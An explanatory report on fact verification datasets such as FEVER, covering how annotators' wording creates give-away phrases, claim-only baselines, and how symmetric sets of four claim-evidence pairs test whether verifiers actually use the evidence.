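# Symmetric and contrastive test sets for fact verification

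## Fact verification and the problem of shortcuts

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text, the *evidence*, supports or contradicts a factual statement, the *claim*. The evidence is usually a sentence or a few. The answer, called the *verdict*, is supports, refutes, or not enough information. A *verifier* is a model that reads the claim and evidence and predicts the verdict. Many verifiers score well on standard tests while making little use of the evidence, because something else in the data predicts the verdict. Symmetric and contrastive test sets are meant to detect this by using claim-evidence pairs that differ little in wording but have opposite verdicts.

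Suppose the claim is that the town library opens on Sundays, and the evidence is a notice on its door giving the hours as Monday to Saturday. The verdict is "refutes". If the notice instead read "open every day", the verdict would be "supports", even though the claim is the same. If it gave only a phone number, the verdict would be "not enough information". The verdict describes how the evidence relates to the claim, not whether the library really opens on Sundays, so an out-of-date notice can refute the claim too. A verifier computes a verdict *f(c, e)* from a claim *c* and evidence *e*. If its output for a given *c* is the same for every *e*, it is not verifying the claim.

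### How annotators made FEVER

Much of the research on this problem uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built from Wikipedia (*FEVER*, 2018). *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) still counts it among the most widely studied benchmarks in the field. Paid annotators wrote all 185,445 of its claims, so none are statements made by politicians or newspapers.

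An annotator received a random sentence from the opening section of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims about the page's subject, each containing a single fact. The annotator then altered those claims in up to six ways. For the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines give these examples:

| Alteration | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
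| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

An altered claim can still be true, as with the claim that Obama visited France, so annotators labelled the claims in a separate step. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that supported or refuted the claim and recorded them as evidence. If Wikipedia did neither, they labelled the claim "not enough information" and attached no evidence.

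The guidelines asked labellers to be strict and not to use their own knowledge. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. The labels are not always that strict. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces a FEVER claim that the character Rogue appears in Canadian comic books, which is labelled as refuted because a sentence says she appears in American ones. By the standard in the Shakira example, the right label seems to be "not enough information". Still, such cases seem to be a minor problem. When Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples, they found only four wrong labels. On a larger sample, agreement among five labellers had a Fleiss kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

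Annotators who have to turn a true statement into a false one often negate it, and there are only a few common ways to write a negation. In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so they redesigned the screen to highlight any altered claim that contained the word. The pattern persisted. *Refutes* makes up about a fifth of FEVER's training claims, yet *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in those claims come with that verdict. The pattern is much the same for "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to". The paper traces these phrases to the way annotators altered the original claims.

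### Finding evidence and judging it

Liu and colleagues describe four stages in a complete fact-checking system: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting the verdict and writing a justification. FEVER covers evidence retrieval and verdict prediction. Given a claim and all of Wikipedia, a system has to find the relevant pages, select the relevant sentences from them, and then decide what those sentences establish about the claim.

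A fact verification system has to find evidence and then judge the claim against it, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which step failed. The first FEVER system, which Thorne and colleagues published with the dataset, gave the right verdict for 50.91% of test claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to produce correct evidence. Its judging component reached 80.82% accuracy on the development set when it was given the right sentences, so most of the loss came from the search for evidence.

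A model can also give the wrong verdict when it has the right evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran a language model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from FEVER and two related datasets, with stores of evidence so small that search could hardly fail. One search delivered complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but accuracy still ranged from 65% to 81% across the datasets. One of the errors concerned a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model had the sentence saying that the holiday does this, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it put *supported* in the verdict field. An automatic check then found no supporting passage and changed the answer to *not enough information*. Search also remains a problem, since accuracy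 fell by 17 to 29 points when the full collections replaced the small stores.

Symmetric and contrastive tests mostly supply the evidence, so a wrong verdict on them reflects how the system judges a claim against that evidence. A good score doesn't show that the same system could find the evidence on Wikipedia itself.

### The link to natural language inference

Once the evidence is given, fact verification has the same form as natural language inference (NLI), the older task of deciding how one sentence, the *premise*, bears on another, the *hypothesis*. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) defines the hypothesis as an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. In fact verification, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the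 hypothesis, and the labels become supports, refutes and not enough information. Bekoulis and colleagues accordingly place fact verification methods in the NLI family. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), FEVER differs from NLI because systems must find the evidence in a large body of text, a step that most of the tests in this report remove.

Although natural language inference (NLI) and fact verification share a form, a model trained for one may not be able to do the other. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the standard NLI dataset. Its 570,000 sentence pairs were collected by having people write sentences about image captions. Thorne and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI on FEVER claims, giving it the correct evidence sentences. It scored 38.54%, compared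 with about 33% for guessing.

In both NLI and fact verification data, certain words can be strong clues to the label. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. When the premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction that she is *not* taking money for any of them. Gururangan and colleagues found that words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction across the dataset, and they attributed this to the habits people fall into when writing such sentences quickly. "Did not" is a similar clue in FEVER, although different people wrote that data for a different purpose. Many of the ideas for dealing with this problem in fact verification come from NLI.

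### Why an ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the verdict in one dataset but does not determine it in the task itself. For example, the words "did not" correlate with the "refutes" label in FEVER, but many sentences containing them are true, and evidence can support them.

The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who illustrate it with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

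At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Machine learning researchers usually collect one body of data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Every regularity in the training set then also appears in the test set, so all three rules score perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues say that nobody can tell the rules apart as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data. Collecting more data of the same sort does not solve the problem.

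FEVER prevents one kind of leak by keeping all the claims from any one Wikipedia page in the same split, so a model can't meet the same page in both training and testing. But the same writing exercise produced the claims in every split. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* reports that 90% of the occurrences of "did not" in the development set are in claims labelled "refutes", an even higher share than in training. On such claims, a rule that always answers "refutes" without reading the evidence would be right about 90% of the time. A verifier that weighs the evidence but makes a few mistakes might get the same score.

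### Claim wording, word overlap and memorised knowledge

The shortcuts a verifier can take depend partly on how it was trained. A BERT-type classifier first learns to fill in hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text, and then, with one extra output layer, learns the task from labelled examples. For verification, it receives the claim and evidence as one sequence with a separator between them, the format that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes for sentence pairs in general. A prompted language model answers without this second stage of training. In the approach of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the user states the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples.

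*Claim wording* is the shortcut that FEVER's construction encourages. During fine-tuning, a BERT-type classifier sees well over a hundred thousand labelled claims, which gives it ample opportunity to learn that "did not" means refutes. The cues can be as blatant as the one in the Labor Day claim, since hardly anyone would write that a public holiday is "incapable of" something unless they had been told to negate a sentence. A model that sees only the claim can learn these cues, so its accuracy is a simple measure of how well wording alone predicts the label.

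*Word overlap* is a shortcut that uses both the claim and the evidence but ignores their meaning. A model that relies on it returns supports when the two share enough words. The best-known demonstration is from NLI. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) note that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" but not "The actor was paid by the judge", although the last sentence uses the same words as the first. In a large NLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that fit the rule that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there, and 261 that break it. Four models trained on this data did well on its ordinary test set, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on new examples built to break the rule, where guessing would give 50%. This is strong evidence that those models relied on word overlap, but it does not settle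 whether fact verification models do, because their evidence is longer and few claims consist entirely of words from it.

*Memorised knowledge* means facts that a model learned in its first round of training and can use without reading the evidence. BERT's training text included all of English Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen much of FEVER's evidence before it saw any claims. Reliance on memorised knowledge is hard to notice because it often gives the right answer, but it fails when the evidence contains new information. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gives the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won one in July 2019. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that high accuracy alone cannot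 show whether a language model depends on the evidence or is recalling the answer.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how well models can judge claims from memory. It tested five prompted language models on claims without evidence, asking for one of two verdicts. On claims from *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables and whose builders took steps to reduce biases, the models got 61% to 64% right, against 50% for guessing. With the evidence they got 76% to 82%. The models were not fine-tuned on FEVEROUS verdicts, so memory is a likelier explanation than learned phrases, though some false claims may simply sound false. They scored higher on claims about climate change, at 72% to 83% without evidence, but the study's recall figures imply that about seven in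 ten of those claims have the same verdict, so a model could get roughly 70% by always giving that answer.

A test that exposes one shortcut can miss another. Suppose a model is given the same claim twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. A model that relies on claim wording or memory alone will return the same verdict both times, so it will get at most one right. A model that relies on word overlap may still get both right if the supporting evidence shares more words with the claim than the refuting evidence does. When a model fails, the test also doesn't show whether it relied on wording or memory. Separating those two takes further controls, such as a claim that states a well-known fact without telltale phrasing, paired with evidence that contradicts it.

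## How much of the verdict the claim gives away

The simplest way to measure how much a claim reveals about its verdict is to remove the evidence. A *claim-only model* is trained on just claims and their verdicts, then predicts the verdicts of new claims from the text of the claims alone. FEVER's development set has equal numbers of the three verdicts, so a model that learned nothing useful from the claims would get about 33.3% right.

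*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* compares three claim-only models with two systems that read evidence:

| Model | Reads evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | No | 33.3% |
| InferSent with random word vectors | No | 54.1% |
| InferSent with GloVe word vectors | No | 57.3% |
| BERT | No | 61.7% |
| First FEVER system | Yes | 52.1% |
| NSMN | Yes | 69.7% |

InferSent is an older sentence classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and combines these to represent the whole sentence. NSMN (neural semantic matching network) was the leading system in the first FEVER competition. BERT came within 8 points of NSMN without reading any evidence, and beat the first FEVER system by almost 10.

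This comparison makes evidence look less useful than it is. The NSMN figure matches the results in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) for claims judged against sentences from the system's own search, so every failed search lowers its score. Failed searches also hurt the first FEVER system, whose judging component did far better when Thorne and colleagues gave it the right sentences. A claim-only model has no search that can fail. BERT is also a stronger language model than either system used. Still, the table shows that the claims carry a lot of information about the verdict, since BERT beat the baseline by 28 points using the claims alone.

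### Wording or knowledge

A claim-only model could reject "Obama has never been to the UK" because of the word "never", or because it has some record of his visits. The researchers tested two versions of InferSent to try to separate these explanations, one with GloVe vectors and one with random vectors. GloVe vectors are learned from a large body of ordinary text and place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so they contain some knowledge of the world that random vectors lack. The random version still scored 54.1%, 21 points above the baseline, and the GloVe version scored only 3 points higher. The researchers conjectured that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only models do well.

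This is convincing for InferSent. The random version could only learn from FEVER's training claims. Any facts it picked up there would rarely help with the development claims, which come from other Wikipedia pages. For example, "Wyatt Earp" is among the ten two-word phrases most associated with *not enough information* in the training claims, but it never occurs in the development claims.

The inference is weaker for BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia, so the researchers used InferSent for this test. BERT's extra 4 points over the GloVe version could come from facts learned in pretraining or from better handling of sentence structure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Even GloVe's 3 points may not come from factual knowledge, because its vectors also encode that "failed" and "refused" are similar words. The scores also can't be divided cleanly into a wording part and a knowledge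 part, since a model can recognise a claim's phrasing and also have learned that the claim is false.

### Finding the give-away phrases

One way to look for give-away phrases is to compute the conditional probability *p*(*l* | *w*), the share of a phrase *w*'s occurrences that come with a verdict *l*, but this favours rare phrases. A phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, has a share of 100% for that verdict, even though it barely helps a model predict the verdicts of other claims.

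*Local mutual information* (LMI) deals with this by multiplying the strength of the association by how often the phrase and the verdict occur together:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the number of times the phrase *w* occurs in claims with verdict *l*, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset. *p*(*l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in claims with verdict *l*. The logarithm is zero if the phrase occurs with the verdict at the same rate as phrases in general, and negative if the rate is lower.

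Suppose a small invented dataset contains 10,000 occurrences of two-word phrases (*bigrams*), 2,000 of them in refuted claims, so that *p*(refutes) is 0.2. With natural logarithms, four of its bigrams might come out like this:

| Bigram | Occurrences | In refuted claims | Share refuted | LMI in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 11,090 |
| purple trousers | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 322 |
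| in the | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| was born | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | −1,726 |

For "did not", the calculation is 80/10,000 × log(0.8/0.2), or 0.008 × 1.386. "Purple trousers" has the higher share, but its LMI is about 34 times smaller because it occurs only twice.

These are some of the top ten bigrams for *refutes* in the real training claims, ranked by LMI:

| Bigram | LMI in training, in millionths | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
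|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

LMI has its own weakness, since a common phrase can rank highly even if it is a fairly poor clue. "To be" ranks above "unable to", although only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims.

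Most of the shares are higher in the development set, but not necessarily because its claims have worse wording. Refuted claims make up about a fifth of the training set and a third of the development set. If annotators used "did not" at the same rates in both, this difference alone would raise the phrase's share from 83% to roughly 90%, the observed figure.

The other two verdicts have weaker cues. Claims containing "least one", presumably from "at least one", are labeled *supports* 90% of the time in the training set and 77% in the development set. For *not enough information*, the top bigram is "worked with". Only 40% of the training claims that contain it have that verdict, compared with about a quarter of all training claims.

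To estimate how many claims this could affect, the researchers took the 1,000 bigrams with the highest LMI for *refutes* in training and looked for them in the development claims. They multiplied 57.6% by 59.5% to estimate that 34.3% of refuted claims could be affected. They describe the 57.6% as the share of refuted claims that contain such a bigram, but the multiplication makes sense only if it is the number of claims with such a bigram, whatever their verdict, divided by the 6,666 refuted claims. On that reading, 59.5% of the claims with a listed bigram were refuted. The corresponding estimates are 32.8% for *supports* and 16.2% for *not enough information*.

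The 34.3% is a rough indication. Many of the 1,000 bigrams are weak clues, and the agreement between training and development shares falls off at around rank 400. But a list of bigrams also misses any cue spread over a longer stretch of the claim.

### The same model with and without evidence

In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) make a fairer comparison than BERT against NSMN because they train the same model both ways. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, once on claims alone and once on claims paired with a second text. For FEVER's supported and refuted claims, that text was the correct evidence.

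| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, three verdicts | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| FEVER, supports and refutes only | 79.09% | 92.24% |
| Liar-Plus, all ratings | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, true and false only | 72.59% | 70.48% |
| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |

On three-way FEVER, the evidence now adds 27 points instead of 8. That figure may partly overstate the gain. Claims labelled *not enough information* have no evidence, so Thorne and Vlachos gave the model random sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim, and a model might learn to recognise such sentences as irrelevant. The two-way result avoids this problem and is more striking, because a model that reads only the claim gets nearly four in five right, where guessing would get half. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, has a similar gap, with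 63.7% for claims alone and 81.2% with complete evidence.

Liar-Plus and MultiFC contain real claims that fact-checking organisations had rated. On these datasets, adding the second text lowered accuracy, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Thorne and Vlachos point out that this text is not evidence in FEVER's sense. They attribute the claim-only scores to political viewpoints in the claims, rather than to the kind of shortcuts FEVER's annotators took when writing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is right, these cues are less artificial than "did not" in FEVER, because some kinds of real claim may be false more often than others.

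### Newer datasets and prompted models

FEVER's problem is not confined to older datasets. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran claim-only models on four datasets. One of their models was a simple statistical classifier that uses only word frequencies. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance over the verdicts so that a model gains little by always choosing the most common one. Compared with random guessing, the classifier gained:

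- 26.7 points on ClimateCheck, which consists of social-media claims about climate
- 15.0 on ClimateFEVER, which pairs climate claims with Wikipedia sentences
- 13.7 on AVeriTeC, which takes its claims from fact-checking websites
- 6.5 on SciFact, whose biomedical claims were the work of experts

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The best fine-tuned claim-only model got 57.5% on AVeriTeC, but always answering *refutes* might do about as well, since nearly 60% of the training claims are refuted.

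On ClimateCheck, the same claim-only model reached 61.8% accuracy, while two top systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition reached 37.0% and 39.7% with evidence. Part of this gap comes from training, because the claim-only model had trained on ClimateCheck claims and the competition systems had been built for other data. The competition systems also often failed to find the right evidence among 394,000 scientific abstracts.

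For a prompted language model, a high claim-only score probably reflects memory more than learned phrases, as with the FEVEROUS claims. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions. It got 81.0% right from the claim alone, 38.1% with evidence from a simple keyword search, and 87.3% with the correct evidence, which is only four more claims than with no evidence. Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on these claims, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Memory may help little with less familiar facts. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025) reports that GPT-4o performed poorly without external data on claims about voting records and OECD statistics.

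### When the evidence gives the verdict away

The opposite test hides the claim and keeps the evidence. An *evidence-only model* should do badly if the evidence is a neutral source, because the same text can support one claim and refute another. But evidence for real claims often comes from the web, where someone may already have called the claim false.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) compares claim-only and evidence-only versions of BERT on claims from two fact-checking websites, Snopes and PolitiFact. For Snopes, it separates evidence that leaks the verdict from evidence that does not. The claim-only model did better when the evidence had no leaks, but the evidence-only model caught up in accuracy, though not in macro-F1, when it did. On PolitiFact claims, the evidence-only model did much better. Whether the claim or the evidence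 alone predicts the verdict better therefore depends on where the data come from.

One remedy is to edit the evidence. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,982 PolitiFact claims from which any analysis published after the claim was removed by hand. On average, this analysis made up 17.79% of the original text.

### Whether a verifier uses what the claim gives away

None of these scores shows that a verifier with access to the evidence ignores it. A claim-only model is a separate model, and it relies on the claim because it has nothing else. The RoBERTa verifier must have used the evidence somehow, though perhaps only through word overlap. On two-way FEVER, the claim-only model got 20.9% of claims wrong and the verifier 7.8%. The verifier therefore correctly judged at least about 63% of the claims that the claim-only model missed, even if all its own mistakes were among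 them. For the claims both models got right, the scores don't show what the verifier relied on.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the objection directly on natural language inference. They chose examples that a simple model had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or from an unordered list of the words, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original context she walks the ox in a green field, and in the new one she rides it through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

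RoBERTa, trained on ordinary data with both sentences, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, compared with 91% on the normal test set. So it did use the premise, but the drop is considerable, and accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Saying that models "don't" ignore the premise therefore seems too strong.

The answer also varies between datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example, which should make the right answer neutral, and counted how often a model abandoned its earlier verdict of entailment or contradiction. On MNLI, a large inference dataset with strong cues in the hypothesis, fine-tuned models did so only 47% to 82% of the time. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD2.0, where models given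 only part of the input also score highly, the figure was at least 97.6%. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to how models behaved when given the full input. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap will also pass this test, because unrelated sentences share few words.

Another approach is to change only the cue and not the substance. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes this for models that judge why an AI agent failed. The researchers move a cue within the record of the agent's actions but leave the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

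For FEVER, symmetric test pairs provide more direct evidence. BERT and NSMN verifiers lose more than 20 points of accuracy on them. Together with the RoBERTa comparison, this drop suggests that FEVER-trained verifiers use the evidence but also rely heavily on the claim.

A low claim-only score also needs caution, because a shortcut can depend on the claim and evidence together. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reports that a claim-only model scored 50% on the part of the VitaminC dataset taken from real Wikipedia edits, the same as always answering *supports*. That is good evidence only against cues in the claims alone. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an extreme example of a shortcut that needs both texts by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Neither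 word alone identified the label, but the two together did, so a model that saw both could score perfectly without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder version in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, even though one noun would hardly help a person. For the hypothesis that a young boy is crying, adding the noun "camera" switched the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, which was correct. The model apparently switched because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

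## Symmetric sets of four

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* uses a dataset that later papers call FEVER Symmetric to test whether verifiers rely on clues in the claim. The dataset consists of *symmetric sets of four*, each of which pairs two claims with two evidence texts in all four ways. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, and each evidence text supports one claim and refutes the other.

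### Building a set

The researchers started each set from a real FEVER claim and its evidence. One example is the claim that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence about his membership of the West Side Crips, a Los Angeles street gang, and the verdict is *refutes*.

They then wrote a new claim and new evidence by hand. The new pair had to have the same verdict as the original but concern a contrary fact. Here, the new claim is "Stanley Williams moved from Cuba to California when he was 15 years old", and the new evidence refutes it by saying that he was born in Havana and didn't leave the country until he died.

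The new texts also had to work with the original ones. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two *cross pairs*, and both must have the opposite verdict. The sentence about Havana supports the original claim, and the sentence about the gang is meant to support the new one:

| | Original evidence: he belonged to a Los Angeles gang | New evidence: he was born in Havana and never left the country |
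|---|---|---|
| Original claim: he stayed in Cuba his whole life | refutes | supports |
| New claim: he moved from Cuba to California at 15 | supports | refutes |

If the original verdict is *supports*, all four verdicts are reversed. For example, in one original pair, the claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence is that he is an English actor and director. "American" replaces "English" in the new claim and the new evidence. Each claim then agrees with the evidence in its own pair and conflicts with the evidence in the other pair.

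Some of these verdicts are questionable. The sentence about the gang mentions neither Cuba nor Williams's age, so it hardly supports the claim that he moved from Cuba at 15. The FEVER guidelines allow that a Colombian singer might also be Canadian, so a sentence calling Tim Roth American does not refute the claim that he is English. "Not enough information" seems the better verdict for both pairs.

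To check the labels, the researchers asked two people to judge a random sample of 285 pairs, with the option of answering "not enough information". The two judges agreed with the dataset's labels in 94% of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Like the Fleiss kappa for FEVER, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is 50% with two equally common labels, so the calculation is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

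The remaining 6% is about 17 of the sampled pairs. A quarter of the dataset is unaltered FEVER pairs, so if all the disagreements were about pairs with new text, the disagreement rate among those pairs would be about 8%. Even a perfect verifier might therefore score several points below 100%, but this many label errors can't explain accuracies below 60%.

### What the design guarantees

The set has two claims, *c₁* and *c₂*, and two evidence texts, *e₁* and *e₂*. Suppose the correct verdict is *refutes* for (*c₁*, *e₁*) and (*c₂*, *e₂*) and *supports* for (*c₁*, *e₂*) and (*c₂*, *e₁*), as in the table above.

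A claim-only model gives *c₁* the same verdict whichever evidence comes with it. The correct verdicts for those two pairs are opposite, so the model gets one right and one wrong. The same goes for *c₂*. The model therefore gets exactly two of the four pairs right, as long as it always answers *supports* or *refutes*. An evidence-only model also gets exactly two right, by the same argument applied to the columns of the table. Either model gets fewer than two right if it answers "not enough information" for any of the pairs.

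In the paper's terms, any word sequence in a claim or in the evidence occurs equally often with each verdict. The argument also applies to any other way of predicting the verdict from the claim alone, including memorised knowledge. One set pairs the claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers first with evidence that he did so for 13 seasons, then with an invented sentence saying that he played only for the Giants. A model that answers from memory gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

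A model could also use both texts without comparing them. Suppose it gives the claim a score *a*(*c*) and the evidence a score *b*(*e*), adds them to get *s*(*c*, *e*), and answers *supports* if the total is positive and *refutes* if it is negative. Then the two diagonals of the table have equal sums:

*s*(*c₁*, *e₁*) + *s*(*c₂*, *e₂*) = *a*(*c₁*) + *a*(*c₂*) + *b*(*e₁*) + *b*(*e₂*) = *s*(*c₁*, *e₂*) + *s*(*c₂*, *e₁*)

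To get all four pairs right, the model would need two negative scores on one diagonal and two positive scores on the other. This is impossible because the two diagonals have the same sum. An additive model therefore gets at most three of the four right. The same limit holds for a cut-off other than zero, since the cut-off can be subtracted from *a*.

Three is achievable, even with a crude rule. Take the set about whether Aristotle spent time in Athens, and let the model start from a score of 1 and subtract 2 for each text that contains a negation:

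| | Original evidence: he joined Plato's Academy in Athens | New evidence: he never visited the place |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: Aristotle spent time in Athens | +1, supports (right) | −1, refutes (right) |
| New claim: Aristotle did not visit Athens | −1, refutes (right) | −3, refutes (wrong) |

So a model can reach 75% on complete sets without comparing the claim with the evidence. Trained models can behave similarly. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) examined models that read a text together with an image. On most of the unbalanced tasks it covered, an additive approximation of the model made nearly the same predictions as the full model, although additive models cannot do most reasoning that connects the two inputs.

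### Features of the pair as a whole

A slightly different rule gets all four Aristotle pairs right: answer *supports* if both texts contain a negation or neither does, and *refutes* otherwise. The rule uses no information about Aristotle or Athens, but it works because it depends on the combination of claim and evidence, which the design does not balance. The design does not balance word overlap either, so in the Tim Roth set a model only has to check whether "English" or "American" appears in both texts.

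*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) concludes that removing all correlations between features and labels requires balancing combinations of features as well as single features. In its toy dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative, each word is equally common with both labels, but a model can still get every training example right by learning which two-word combinations go with which label.

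Symmetric sets partly achieve this, because they balance combinations of any length within the claim or within the evidence. They can't balance every feature of the pair, because one such feature is whether the evidence supports the claim. If that were balanced too, even a careful reader couldn't determine the verdict. A high score on complete sets can therefore rule out reliance on the claim alone or the evidence alone, but not every shortcut.

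### The first results

The full test set contains 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Of the originals, 99 have the verdict *supports* and 140 have *refutes*. The researchers tested three verifiers trained on FEVER: BERT, ESIM and NSMN. ESIM is an older inference model, and NSMN is a variation of it.

| Model | Ordinary FEVER, supports and refutes only | Generated pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
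| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

These results come from ordinary training. A training method discussed later gives extra weight to claims whose give-away phrases suggest the wrong verdict. It raised the scores of ESIM and BERT by about three points.

A score of 50% may be the wrong baseline for the generated pairs. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) describes reliance on cues in the claims as equivalent to a random guess on this test. That is true of complete sets, but the scores in the table seem to leave out the original pairs. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) lists BERT's 58.3% as a result on 717 pairs, which is three times 239.

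Leaving out the original pairs changes a claim-only model's score. The new claim still appears with both verdicts, so the model gets one of those two pairs right. The original claim now appears only once, with evidence that reverses its original verdict, so the model gets that pair right only if it would have got the original pair wrong. It therefore gets one or two of the three pairs right in each set. If it would be right on a share *p* of the original pairs, its accuracy on the generated pairs is (2 − *p*) / 3.

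Thorne and Vlachos trained a claim-only RoBERTa model that correctly classified 79% of FEVER's supported and refuted claims. At that rate, a claim-only model would score about 40% on the generated pairs. BERT's 58.3% would then be about 18 points better than ignoring the evidence, rather than the 8 points implied by a 50% baseline. The formula also explains how a model can score below chance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that TinyBERT, a small model used as a weak learner, scored 69.4% on FEVER's development set but 43.1% on the symmetric test.

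For NSMN, the calculation is more exact, because the researchers chose only original pairs that NSMN had judged correctly. A claim-only model that also judged every original pair correctly would get exactly one of the three generated pairs right in each set, or 33.3%. An additive model would get at most two of three, or 66.7%, since it can't get all four pairs right. NSMN scored 58.7%, so it must have used both texts, but it could have reached that score without comparing them.

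### Objections to the sample

The choice of original pairs may have made the drop larger. The researchers wanted to see how far performance fell on the new pairs, so they started from cases that NSMN had classified correctly. Claims with give-away phrases are probably more common among these than in FEVER as a whole, because a model that relies on such phrases would get them right. When the new evidence reverses the verdict, relying on the same phrase produces the wrong answer. ESIM and BERT played no part in the selection and still dropped by more than NSMN, but they probably classify many of the same claims correctly, so the selection may have inflated their drops too. It seems unlikely, though, to account for most of a fall of over 20 points.

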